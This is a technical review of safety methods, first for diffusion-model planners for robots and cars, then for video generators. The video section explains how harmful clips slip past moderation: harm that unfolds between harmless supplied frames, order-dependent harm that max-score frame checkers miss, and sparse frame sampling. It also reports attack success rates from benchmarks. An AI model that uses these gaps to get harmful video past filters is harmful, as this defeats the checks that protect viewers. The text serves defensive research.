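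A plan that also obeys a model of the robot's motion has no such jumps, but the robot could still clip the pillar between two safe waypoints. If its top speed is v and it passes the waypoints on time, Δt apart, it is never more than vΔt/2 from the nearest one. Keeping every waypoint at least that far from the pillar therefore prevents a collision. At 1 metre per second, with waypoints 0.1 seconds apart, this margin is 5 centimetres.

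Execution adds further errors. Suppose wheel slip takes the robot up to 8 centimetres off its plan, and its camera misplaces the pillar by up to 10 centimetres. The margin then has to be 23 centimetres, and safety depends on these error limits being right.

### Penalty gradients

The simplest design is guidance with h as the reward. *D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026) derives a shift of β∇h/θ in the centre of each denoising step, where β is the step's noise variance and θ is a temperature. Lowering θ strengthens the guidance.

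Penalty gradients don't guarantee safety, because the learned score can outweigh them. In Sayar and colleagues' tests of a robot arm among static obstacles, CoBL, a planner of this kind, always reached the goal without a collision but satisfied all the safety constraints in only 5% of runs. A stronger penalty can also make the plan much worse at its task. In *SafeDiffuser*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) added obstacles to a maze and used a penalty gradient to steer Diffuser around them. The lowest value of the safety function rose only from −0.98 to −0.79, while the task score fell from 1.60 to 0.38.

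### Corrections at each denoising step

SafeDiffuser replaces the penalty with a constraint. At each denoising step, it computes the change that the model would make to every planned state. A small optimisation then finds the closest change u that satisfies

∇h · u + ε (h − m) ≥ 0

where m is a small margin and ε sets how fast unsafe states must recover. The condition drives h towards m exponentially in denoising time. If a noisy state starts with h = −4 and m is 0.1, it is safe by the end as long as ε times the total denoising time is at least 3.7.

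The theorem guarantees that every state in the finished plan is safe if the safety function is known and differentiable and the denoising steps are sufficiently small. It doesn't cover the robot's dynamics or its motion between planned states. Xiao and colleagues suggest using a separate lower-level controller for those.

In the maze, the lowest value of the safety function was 0.01 and the task score was 1.52, close to Diffuser's 1.60. However, every run of the basic version contained a "local trap", a waypoint stuck at the edge of an obstacle and separated from the previous waypoint by a large jump. This can happen when noise leaves a waypoint on the wrong side of an obstacle. Once the waypoint is safe, the constraint stops the model from moving it back across the obstacle to join its neighbours.

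Xiao and colleagues offer two remedies. One relaxes the constraint early in denoising and tightens it later, and the other gradually raises the required value of h. At least one trapped state still occurred in 46% of runs with the first remedy and 47% with the second. Applying the relaxed version only during the last ten denoising steps left 39% of runs with a trapped state and 8% with two or more.

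Constrained Diffusers corrects the samples in three other ways. The first, projection, replaces the whole plan after each denoising step with the nearest one that satisfies the constraints. If the projection succeeds, the finished plan satisfies them exactly. But projection distorts the distribution. If a waypoint's position y is a standard Gaussian and only y ≥ 0 is safe, projection puts half of all samples at exactly y = 0. Exact conditioning would leave almost none at the boundary, where a small execution error can cause a violation.

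The other two methods look for the distribution q of plans that is closest to the model's distribution p in relative entropy and satisfies E[g(x)] ≤ 0, where g is positive for unsafe plans. The primal-dual method alternates between

x ← x + (β/2) [∇ log p(x) − λ ∇g(x)] + √β z

λ ← max(0, λ + η E[g(x)])

where z is Gaussian noise and η is a step size. The weight λ grows for as long as the plans violate the constraint on average. The augmented Lagrangian method adds a squared penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that the primal-dual method converges to a local optimum as the number of denoising steps goes to infinity, under assumptions that include an accurate score.

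Because this constraint applies to an average, very safe plans can offset unsafe ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest preventing this by replacing g with its positive part, which is zero for safe plans. But their smooth approximation of the positive part, g / (1 + exp(−g)), is negative for safe plans. If half the plans have g = 0.4 and the other half have g = −1.28, the approximation averages slightly below zero, so the constraint holds even though half the plans are unsafe.

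Zhang and colleagues also apply the discrete barrier condition to neighbouring planned states. A second network, the inverse dynamics model, then predicts the action that leads from the current state to the next planned one. The robot executes this action and plans again. They tested the method on two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the snake-like Swimmer, with a limit on how fast one joint may turn. The table gives the total size of the violations:

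| Method | Hopper, planned | Hopper, executed | Swimmer, planned | Swimmer, executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 2.55 | 2.61 | 8.38 | 1.12 |
| SafeDiffuser | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Projection | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Primal-dual | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

On Swimmer, the methods with perfectly safe plans had far more violations in execution than those with slightly unsafe plans. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the inverse dynamics model, which should predict actions better for plans that resemble its training data. For projected plans on Hopper, the barrier condition also reduced violations in execution to 0.29, from 0.42 when each state only had to be safe.

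The primal-dual method took 0.0027 seconds per denoising step on Hopper, compared with 0.93 for SafeDiffuser. This comparison overstates the method's advantage, because Xiao and colleagues also have a version of SafeDiffuser that solves the optimisation with a formula. In their own Hopper test, that version took 0.040 seconds per step, compared with 0.038 for plain Diffuser.

### Filters along the planned motion

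Ku and Lyu (2026), in *PC-Diffuser*, apply the barrier condition in content time, along the path that a car would drive. Their program does the following at each denoising step:

1. It predicts the clean trajectory.
2. It simulates a controller that follows this trajectory in a simple model of a car.
3. It keeps the controller's steering but changes the speed as little as possible to satisfy the barrier condition.
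4. It adds noise to the corrected trajectory and continues denoising.

In this method, h is the gap between two cars minus a safety margin, with each car represented by a line along its length. Measuring from the cars' centres would exaggerate the danger in narrow lanes. Changing only the speed keeps the car on the path the diffusion model generated.

The paper proves that a suitable speed always exists, since the car can stop and h doesn't change while it stands still. The proof relies on two strong assumptions. First, the car must be able to take any speed at once, including zero. Stopping from 10 metres per second within 0.1 seconds would take about ten times the acceleration of gravity. Second, the other cars must stand still. The program uses their predicted positions, but its formula for the change in h has no term for their motion, and a moving car can still hit a stationary one. In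 practice, the optimisation also contains slack variables, which let it break a constraint that it can't satisfy.

Ku and Lyu tested the method in nuPlan, a driving simulator based on recorded city traffic. From a standard test set, they chose the 68 scenarios in which the base planner collides. The driving score runs from 0 to 1 and also covers progress and comfort.

| Method | Collision rate | Driving score |
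|---|---|---|
| Base diffusion planner | 100% | 0.00 |
| Penalty gradient | 74.3% | 0.15 |
| SafeDiffuser, three versions | 78.6% to 88.6% | 0.07 to 0.15 |
| Model predictive control with a barrier | 79.3% | 0.10 |
| PC-Diffuser, finished plan only | 16.9% | 0.47 |
| PC-Diffuser, every denoising step | 10.3% | 0.59 |

The base planner's 100% results from how the scenarios were chosen, and rerunning it with different noise might avoid some of the collisions. The percentages for the competing methods correspond to 70 scenarios instead of 68, but neither issue could explain such a large gap. The driving score rose from 0.83 to 0.88 on the whole test set, and from 0.69 to 0.78 on a separate set of hard scenarios.

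Replacing the simulated controller with a method that ignores the car's dynamics raised the collision rate to 21.3%, still far below the other methods' rates, so keeping the planned path seems to account for much of the benefit. Correcting every denoising step takes five times as long as the base planner and allows only two plans per second, so a car at 10 metres per second travels 5 metres between plans.

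Ku and Lyu attribute the remaining collisions mainly to simulated cars that swarm the planner's car from all sides. They also acknowledge that their method reacts to other drivers without anticipating how those drivers will respond, and they suggest barrier functions that allow for uncertain predictions.

### Adding model predictive control

Model predictive control computes a short sequence of controls that satisfies explicit constraints, applies the first control and then repeats the process. DPCC, an earlier planner, uses it to correct a diffusion model's plan during denoising. However, if the diffusion model's first guess is poor, the optimisation may not find a safe plan in the time available.

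Sayar and colleagues improve the first guess with two gradients. One comes from a barrier function and pushes the plan away from obstacles. The other comes from a control Lyapunov function, here the squared distance to the goal, which should shrink at every step. During the last 10 of 20 denoising steps, the optimisation then replaces the plan with a nearby one that obeys the robot model and has h ≥ 0 at every planned state.

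If the optimisation succeeds, the planned states are safe under that model. The method assumes that the planner knows every obstacle's future positions, and it doesn't guarantee that the optimisation will succeed. The final constraint only requires h ≥ 0, so a plan could end with the system just in front of an obstacle and moving too fast for the next plan to avoid it.

In simulation with a Franka robot arm, the table gives the share of runs that reached the goal and satisfied every safety constraint:

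| Setting | D-SafeMPC | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|
| Static obstacles | 80% | 90% (DPCC) |
| Moving obstacles, first setting | 100% | 80% (DPCC) |
| Moving obstacles, second setting | 87.5% | 77.5% (CoBL) |
| Moving obstacles, third setting | 92.5% | 80% (CoBL) |

Each planner was evaluated only 20 times, so the difference for static obstacles is two runs. The results for moving obstacles are more convincing because D-SafeMPC came first in all three settings. It was also faster than the other planners that use model predictive control, though slower than Diffuser.

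### Executing each step as it is generated

In *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics*, Jang, Ancha and colleagues (2026) remove the separate time variable for denoising. Their planner, SafeStreamingFlow, starts from the robot's current state and predicts the next one, so each sampling step is also a step in content time. A simple controller computes the force needed to reach the predicted state, and a filter makes the smallest change to this force that satisfies a barrier condition.

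A force changes the velocity first and the position one step later. Jang and colleagues therefore apply the decay condition twice. With γ₁ and γ₂ between 0 and 1, they define

ψ(now) = h(next) − (1 − γ₁) h(now)

and require ψ(next) ≥ (1 − γ₂) ψ(now). If the robot starts with both h and ψ non-negative and the filter satisfies this condition at every step, h stays non-negative.

The theorem applies to a model that moves in discrete steps, and it holds only while the filter can find a suitable force. Jang and colleagues don't prove that the filter always can. In the largest maze, the filter sometimes found none, and a few runs entered the forbidden region.

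One correction per executed step also saves computation. For a plan of 384 states and 256 denoising steps, a method that corrects every state at every denoising step solves about 98,000 small optimisation problems, while SafeStreamingFlow solves 384.

Jang and colleagues compared it with other planners on simulated racing tracks, on Hopper with a limit on body height, and in a simulated warehouse. In the table, all plans from both methods passed the safety check before execution, so the violations occurred afterwards. Times are per trajectory, except for Hopper, where they are per action.

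| Task | SafeDiffuser: violations | SafeDiffuser: success | SafeDiffuser: time | SafeStreamingFlow: violations | SafeStreamingFlow: success | SafeStreamingFlow: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, Budapest | 80% | 0% | 20.0 s | 20% | 73% | 4.0 s |
| Racing, Catalunya | 0% | 0% | 21.7 s | 0% | 99% | 4.0 s |
| Hopper | 85% | score 16.6 | 1.01 s | 0% | score 51.4 | 0.007 s |
| Warehouse | 19% | 34% | 7.8 s | 1% | 51% | 2.6 s |

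The 20% on the Budapest track shows that matching the two clocks isn't enough if the robot doesn't report its real position. In the racing tests, the planner instead fed its own predicted states back into the model. In the warehouse, switching from predicted to measured states reduced violations from 7% to 1%.

SafeDiffuser's 85% on Hopper seems to conflict with the small violations that Zhang and colleagues report during execution, but the constraints differ. Jang and colleagues also appear to count runs with any violation, whereas Zhang and colleagues measure the total size of violations. A 1,000-step run with one brief, minor violation would count fully on the first measure but add little to the second.

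Classical search is still highly competitive when a map is available. In the warehouse, the planner RRT* succeeded in 56% of runs with no violations, taking 3.4 seconds on average.

Because it predicted one step at a time, a network that received both position and velocity learned to extend the current motion and almost ignored the goal. The final design hides the velocity when predicting the next position. Its training error was much higher, but in the largest maze it reached the goal in 89.7% of runs with measured states, compared with 5.8% for the network that received both inputs.

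### Certified guidance

*Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (Giacomarra, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) restricts the noise a plan starts from instead of changing the generated plan. For a deterministic generator, the method searches for regions of noise in which every value z leads to a plan that meets the requirements, then samples only from those regions.

The requirements are formulas in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about time, such as "the robot always stays outside the pillar and reaches the goal within ten seconds." To certify a region, a neural-network verifier computes upper and lower bounds on the generator's output for all noises in that region. If even the worst value within these bounds satisfies the formula, every plan generated from the region does too.

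A generated plan then satisfies the formula with probability 1, provided the bounds are correct. Within the certified regions, noise samples keep their original relative probabilities, as paths do under exact conditioning. But the verifier may miss some safe regions. If it certifies only noise samples that lead north of the pillar, no generated plan goes south, even if half of the safe plans do.

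Bounds become looser as networks grow. Simple interval arithmetic, for instance, gives z − z a range of −0.2 to 0.2 when z lies between 0.4 and 0.6, although the answer is always 0. Over many layers, such errors can make the bounds useless. More exact methods need more computation and are harder to apply to large networks. Giacomarra and colleagues report that their certified models always met the requirements on four planning benchmarks. The certificate covers only the generated plan, so a robot can still enter an unsafe state if a wheel slips and takes it off that plan.

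### Blocked goals and wrong models

Safety constraints can make the goal unreachable. If a parked car blocks the lane, a filter that changes only the speed will leave the vehicle waiting behind it indefinitely. Ku and Lyu return the corrected plan to the diffusion model, which can then adapt it in later denoising steps. This works only if the model assigns some probability to a route around the obstacle. In D-SafeMPC, the goal and barrier gradients can cancel when an obstacle lies between the robot and the goal. Sayar and colleagues increase the weight of the barrier gradient near obstacles, which favours safety but doesn't provide a route around them.

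When a requirement is impossible to meet, trying to force it can be worse than stopping. Giacomarra and colleagues warn that ordinary guidance may then push the model away from its training data, where its output is unreliable. SafeDiffuser's corrections appear milder in the maze, where its plans had an average negative log-likelihood of 4.58, close to Diffuser's 4.50, compared with 6.96 for the penalty gradient. In the racing tests, however, Jang and colleagues found SafeDiffuser's waypoints on the Catalunya track scattered across the whole range of the data.

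Trajectories can also become unsafe when the planner has incomplete information about its surroundings. Zhang and colleagues tested planners for a rolling ball that had a moving obstacle's current position but not its future motion. The violation rate was 37.7% for Diffuser, 21.9% for SafeDiffuser and 2.2% for the primal-dual method. Frequent replanning with current observations therefore helped a great deal, but the barrier condition could not guarantee safety when the obstacle's future motion was unknown.

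The filters described above generally need the robot's equations of motion, which are sometimes unknown even when a simulator can try out a plan. Liu, Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Safe Planning for Black-Box Systems via MAP Inference with Truncated Diffusion Priors*, stop denoising once the model has settled on a route. Using only the results of trial runs, they then search for the most probable plan near that route, with a penalty for breaking the barrier condition. They show that the plan still satisfies this condition if the approximation errors stay below a limit they derive. An inaccurate simulator could still lead to an unsafe plan.

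Jang and colleagues tested their planner only in simulation, as did Ku and Lyu. Sayar and colleagues also ran theirs on a physical Franka arm among static obstacles, but they reduced the arm's dynamic limits to 5% of normal to keep control errors small. Repeating the test at higher speeds, while recording the arm's position between waypoints, would show how much margin the planner needs in practice.

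## Keeping generated video safe between harmless frames

Video services can't measure harm the way a robot's safety filter measures the distance to a pillar, so they check the prompt, the supplied pictures and sometimes the generated frames. When a user supplies the first and last frames, approving the prompt and both pictures is not enough, because the model generates every frame in between. If two people are arguing in the first frame and standing apart in the last, the video could show the argument ending calmly or turning into a fight. *Between Safe Boundaries* (2026) notes that text-to-video models can generate a harmful middle even when the descriptions of the start and the end are each harmless.

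### Harm that no single frame shows

Some harmful middles contain a frame that a checker would reject if it examined it. In others, the harm depends on the order of the frames. Miao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) call this temporal risk in *T2VSafetyBench* and distinguish three kinds. In sequential action, each frame looks harmless but the whole action does not. In dynamic variation, one thing turns into another. In coherent context, harmless elements combine over time into something harmful, as when a billboard shows two short messages that together spell an obscenity. These are three of the benchmark's 14 categories, which also include violence, sexual content, misinformation and trademark misuse.

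Many checkers give each frame a harm score s and reject the clip if the highest score is above a threshold:

score(clip) = max s(frame), taken over all frames

Shuffling the frames does not change the maximum. As Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, if a clip is harmful only in its original order, a checker that uses the maximum and accepts the harmless shuffled version must also accept the original. The same holds for any checker that averages features over the frames.

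They tested this on 61 clips that had passed a checker of eight sampled frames, but that a model reading the frames in order had judged harmful. Each of 110 people saw the clips in only one form:

| Form | Clips that viewers would block |
|---|---|
| Original video | 70.6% |
| Eight stills | 59.8% |
| Shuffled video | 16.0% |
| Reversed video | 12.9% |
| Single frame | 9.8% |

Viewers would have blocked about 5% of harmless comparison clips. Shuffling also makes a video hard to follow, which could lower the block rate by itself. The reversed video is better evidence than the shuffled one because its motion is still smooth.

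Checking more frames solves part of the problem. A checker that samples k of N frames has at most a kd/N chance of sampling any frame from a harmful stretch of d frames. For 8 of 97 frames and a stretch of six, this limit is about 49%. When Cao, Guo and colleagues scored all 97 frames of 107 clips that had passed the eight-frame check, they found an unsafe frame in 35, while the other 72 passed on every frame.

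### Supplied pictures and unrequested harm

*SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the risk in models given a first frame. It used 392 picture-prompt pairs, in many of which the picture and the prompt were each harmless on their own. For instance, a picture of hands beside a kitchen knife could begin a cooking lesson or an act of violence. GPT-4o scored the resulting videos for harm from 0 to 100. Average scores for five older models ranged from 17.1 for Gen-3 Turbo to 44.5 for CogVideoX. Checkers given only the text or only the picture failed about 80% of the time in seven of the ten categories.

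Gen-3 Turbo's low score is partly due to its weakness at following prompts, where it also scored lowest, at 46.9 against CogVideoX's 66.8. Its service also refused some of the inputs. The benchmark's prompts were meant to lead to violations, so these scores do not measure how often an ordinary request produces one.

In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026) come closer to that question, though only for text prompts. They gave a small model 130 plainly harmless requests on risky subjects, and automatic labeling marked 23.8% of the clips as harmful. It also marked 2.7% of the clips from 225 requests on ordinary subjects as harmful, which they treat as the labeling error rate. The labels may well be wrong more often on risky subjects, so the true rate of harm there could be lower than 23.8%. A prompt filter blocked 20.8% of the same harmless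 requests, a high false-alarm rate if the filter is judged by what users asked for.

Most of this unrequested harm was visible in single frames, so harm that depends on the order of frames is probably the smaller part of it. But ordinary checkers are least able to catch that part.

### Predicting the middle from the prompt

Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TrajShield*, try to find a harmful middle before the video exists. A language model predicts where the prompt leads and then changes it:

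1. It splits the prompt into scene, action and intent. The scene covers the people, the setting and the visual style. The action becomes three states, a beginning, a middle and an end, and the language model fills in whatever the prompt leaves out.
2. It gives each state up to three risk scores between 0 and 1. One is for harm in the state itself, one for the change from the previous state, and one for where the action is heading. The highest score counts.
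3. It finds the first state whose risk is above a threshold.
4. It keeps the scene and the earlier states, and rewrites the action from that state onwards.

Given a prompt about a heated argument, the method might predict shoving in the middle and a fight at the end. If the shoving is the first state above the threshold, the method rewrites the prompt so that the argument continues as a tense verbal standoff. Scoring the changes between states lets the method catch an escalation even when each state looks acceptable on its own. But the method also scores where the action is heading, so if the argument seems bound to end in a fight, the first state already scores high and the method has to rewrite the action from the beginning.

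The main test used 50 unsafe prompts from each of T2VSafetyBench's 14 categories and six video models. The attack success rate, meaning the share of clips that a judge model found harmful in the intended way, fell from an average of 70.2% to 17.8%. The reported average reduction of 52.44% is therefore in percentage points. In the three temporal categories, the average fell from 66.6% to 14.3%. Simpler defences did less well:

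| Defence | Pixverse 5.5 | Veo 3.1 | Sora 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 70.0% | 70.3% | 90.7% |
| Keyword blacklist | 62.3% | 58.7% | 82.4% |
| Text classifier | 45.9% | 34.6% | 68.3% |
| Plain rewriting by a language model | 31.3% | 42.2% | 51.6% |
| TrajShield | 15.6% | 16.0% | 20.9% |

Human annotators gave nearly the same rates for these three models. On 300 harmless prompts, the match between prompt and video hardly changed. The largest drop was from 0.717 to 0.701, on Veo. These scores don't show how often TrajShield rewrote a harmless prompt.

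Without the final rewriting step, the rate for sequential action on Kling was 64%, compared with 12% for the full method and 28% with no defence at all. This is hard to explain. The incomplete version may have spelled out actions that the original prompt left vague, or the runs may not be comparable. The rate also varied with the choice of language model, ranging from 16% to 42% for gore on Kling across five models.

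TrajShield works from a sequence of states predicted in text, and the video model may generate something different. Three states are also too few for a long or complicated clip, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge. They tested it only with text prompts. With a supplied last frame, the rewritten prompt could contradict that frame. If the frame shows one of the two people on the ground, a prompt for a verbal standoff does not explain how that person got there, and the model may generate the most familiar explanation, as it did with the dog that turned round.

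### Changing the inputs or the weights

Ma, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptGuard*, check the prompt and the first picture together. With a safe prompt and an unsafe picture, their detector was right 94.4% of the time, compared with 83.7% for the best general vision-language model they tried. When it raises an alarm, the program weakens the unsafe meaning of the prompt. It represents each word by a vector t, and for a single unsafe concept with direction e, of length 1, it replaces the vectors of the risky words by

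t − (t · e) e

which removes the part of t that points towards the concept. In practice it removes 15 concepts at once, and only during the first 13 denoising steps. An image editor also alters the supplied picture.

On 100 unsafe inputs, the method reduced the share of harmful videos from 90% to 10%. The share was 62% when only the picture was edited, and 80% with SAFREE, an earlier method that changes only the text. However, the method edits the picture the user supplied, so it gives up the fixed endpoint to make the frames in between safer.

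A developer could instead change the model's weights, for example by fine-tuning it to forget a concept. This lowers the prior probability of every interior that contains the concept, whatever the prompt and frames. Pang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation*, warn that such fine-tuning takes a lot of computation, may reduce quality and needs adjusting for each model. They left most of these methods out of their comparison because they were built for image models, whose attention layers differ. Forgetting a concept also affects legitimate uses, such as a first-aid film that needs to show blood.

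### Steering and stopping during denoising

Safety guidance leaves the weights alone. It replaces the blank prompt in classifier-free guidance with a description u of unsafe content:

(1 − w) v(x | u) + w v(x | y)

With w above 1, the sampler moves towards the user's prompt y and away from u. Pang and colleagues switch to this form when a detector raises an alarm. The form comes from Safe Latent Diffusion, an image method that they also tested on three older video models. Its weakest setting removed nudity from between 43% and 67% of unsafe clips, and its strongest from between 75% and 86%, but the strongest setting also changes harmless videos. *Pulling The REINS* (2026) instead steers the model's hidden states, and covers both text-to-video and image-to-video models. This steering is most effective about halfway through the model's layers.

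The detector of Pang and colleagues, called Latent Variable Defense, can also stop a video before it is finished. At each early denoising step, a separate classifier examines the predicted clean clip, and the program stops if enough of the classifiers vote that it is unsafe. For a model called MagicTime, the results were:

| When the check takes place | Harmful clips caught | Harmless clips stopped |
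|---|---|---|
| First 5 of 50 steps | 87% | 5% |
| First 20 steps | 99% | 2% |
| After the last step | 98% | 44% |

It seems odd that the check on the finished video raises the most false alarms. That check used one classifier, whereas the 20-step check combined the votes of 20, so combining the votes of several classifiers on the finished video might work just as well.

Stopping a clip after five steps saves 90% of its generation time, but accepted clips still need the full run. The test set had equal numbers of harmful and harmless clips, which makes false alarms look less important than they would be in use. If one request in a hundred led to a harmful clip, two of every three clips that the 20-step check stopped would be harmless.

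Pang and colleagues also tested the detector on image-to-video models without retraining it. With the same 20 steps and voting rule, it caught 97% of harmful clips from VideoCrafter and 87% from AnimateDiff. But the input pictures were already unsafe, so the test provides little evidence of how well the detector catches harm that begins after a harmless first frame.

### Checking what comes out

Miao and colleagues looked at which videos services refused or delivered in 2024 and inferred that Gen-3 and Stable Video Diffusion checked finished videos, while Pika checked only the prompt. A service that checks finished videos can hold each one back until the check is complete. A service that streams video as it generates it has already shown the earlier frames by the time it finds a problem.

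Cao, Ding and colleagues therefore count how many harmful frames a viewer sees before the stream stops. Their guard is a small network that reads hidden states which the generator has already computed. It passes only suspicious chunks of the stream to a slower video-language model, which decides whether to stop. For prompts that asked for harmful content, with 81 frames per stream, they found:

| Check | Harmful frames shown | Harmless streams stopped | Checking time per stream |
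|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 0% | 0 s |
| Image checker, 16 frames per second | 9.4 | 1.3% | 4.6 s |
| Video-language model on every chunk | 0.9 | 1.8% | 1.9 s |
| Guard, then video-language model | 2.4 | 0.4% | 0.6 s |

The video-language model also helped decide which frames counted as harmful, which favours the last two rows. When people judged 70 complete streams, the results were similar: 48.6 harmful frames without a check, 3.1 with the guard and 1.2 with the video-language model on every chunk. Harmful sequences of actions remained the hardest category.

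The guard's advantage disappeared on 509 requests that did not name any harm. It let through an average of 3.3 harmful frames, while an image checker that examined only two frames per second let through 2.1. The guard's training videos came from requests that asked for harm. Retraining it on requests that did not name harm reduced harmful frames by just under a third.

### With both frames fixed

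None of these tests supplied both a first and a last frame:

| Method | Where it acts | Supplied frames in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| TrajShield | Prompt | None |
| ConceptGuard | Prompt, picture and early denoising | First frame, which it edits |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | Denoising | None |
| Latent Variable Defense | Denoising | None, or one unsafe picture |
| Streaming guard | Each chunk of output | None |

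Steering during denoising could change only the frames between the two given ones. It is an open question whether those frames would still join smoothly to both ends, especially when the guidance is strong.

The simplest option is to check the finished clip and, if it fails, generate another from the same frames with new noise. This amounts to exact conditioning on passing the check, so its safety depends on the checker. If 24% of generated clips are harmful and the checker catches 83% of those, about 5% of the accepted clips are still harmful. If no harmless clip can connect the two frames, generating again won't help, and the service has to refuse.

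A direct test would take pairs of frames from ordinary videos, generate many clips connecting each pair and have people mark the harmful ones. Running each defence on the same pairs would show how much harm it prevents, how many good clips it loses and whether the last frame still matches the one supplied.

### Why harm has no distance function

People can agree on the safety function h for the round pillar by measuring it. For video, an h that depends on a single frame can't capture temporal risk, where frames that are harmless individually form a harmful sequence. A designer could make h depend on all the frames so far, but someone would still have to decide which sequences are harmful.

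People do not fully agree on which videos are unsafe. Pang and colleagues began with 2,112 generated videos that they considered unsafe, but their survey participants consistently marked only 937 of them as unsafe. In the audit by Cao, Ding and colleagues, 50 participants agreed strongly on most chunks. Of the chunks that the automatic labels flagged, 96.1% were truly harmful if borderline cases count as harmful, and 81.4% if they count as safe. Two automatic labelling systems also disagreed on how much was harmful, with one flagging 38.1% of chunks and the other 22.0%.

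Whether a generated video is harmful sometimes depends on context outside the video. Ma, Liu and colleagues give the example of a generated clip in which two rival politicians hug. It misleads people who take it for news footage, but it might be harmless as labelled satire. The frames are identical in both cases, so no method that uses only the frames can distinguish them.

The streaming guard does come with a formal guarantee, but it concerns false alarms. Cao, Ding and colleagues record the guard's highest score on each of n harmless streams and set the threshold at the value ranked

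⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

from the bottom, where the brackets mean rounding up. A new harmless stream of the same kind then has at most a probability α of triggering the slower check. With 112 streams and α = 1%, the threshold is simply the highest score among them. On new harmless streams, the guard triggered the check 3.5% of the time, which can happen because the guarantee holds only on average over possible sets of calibration streams. It puts no limit on how many harmful frames get through.
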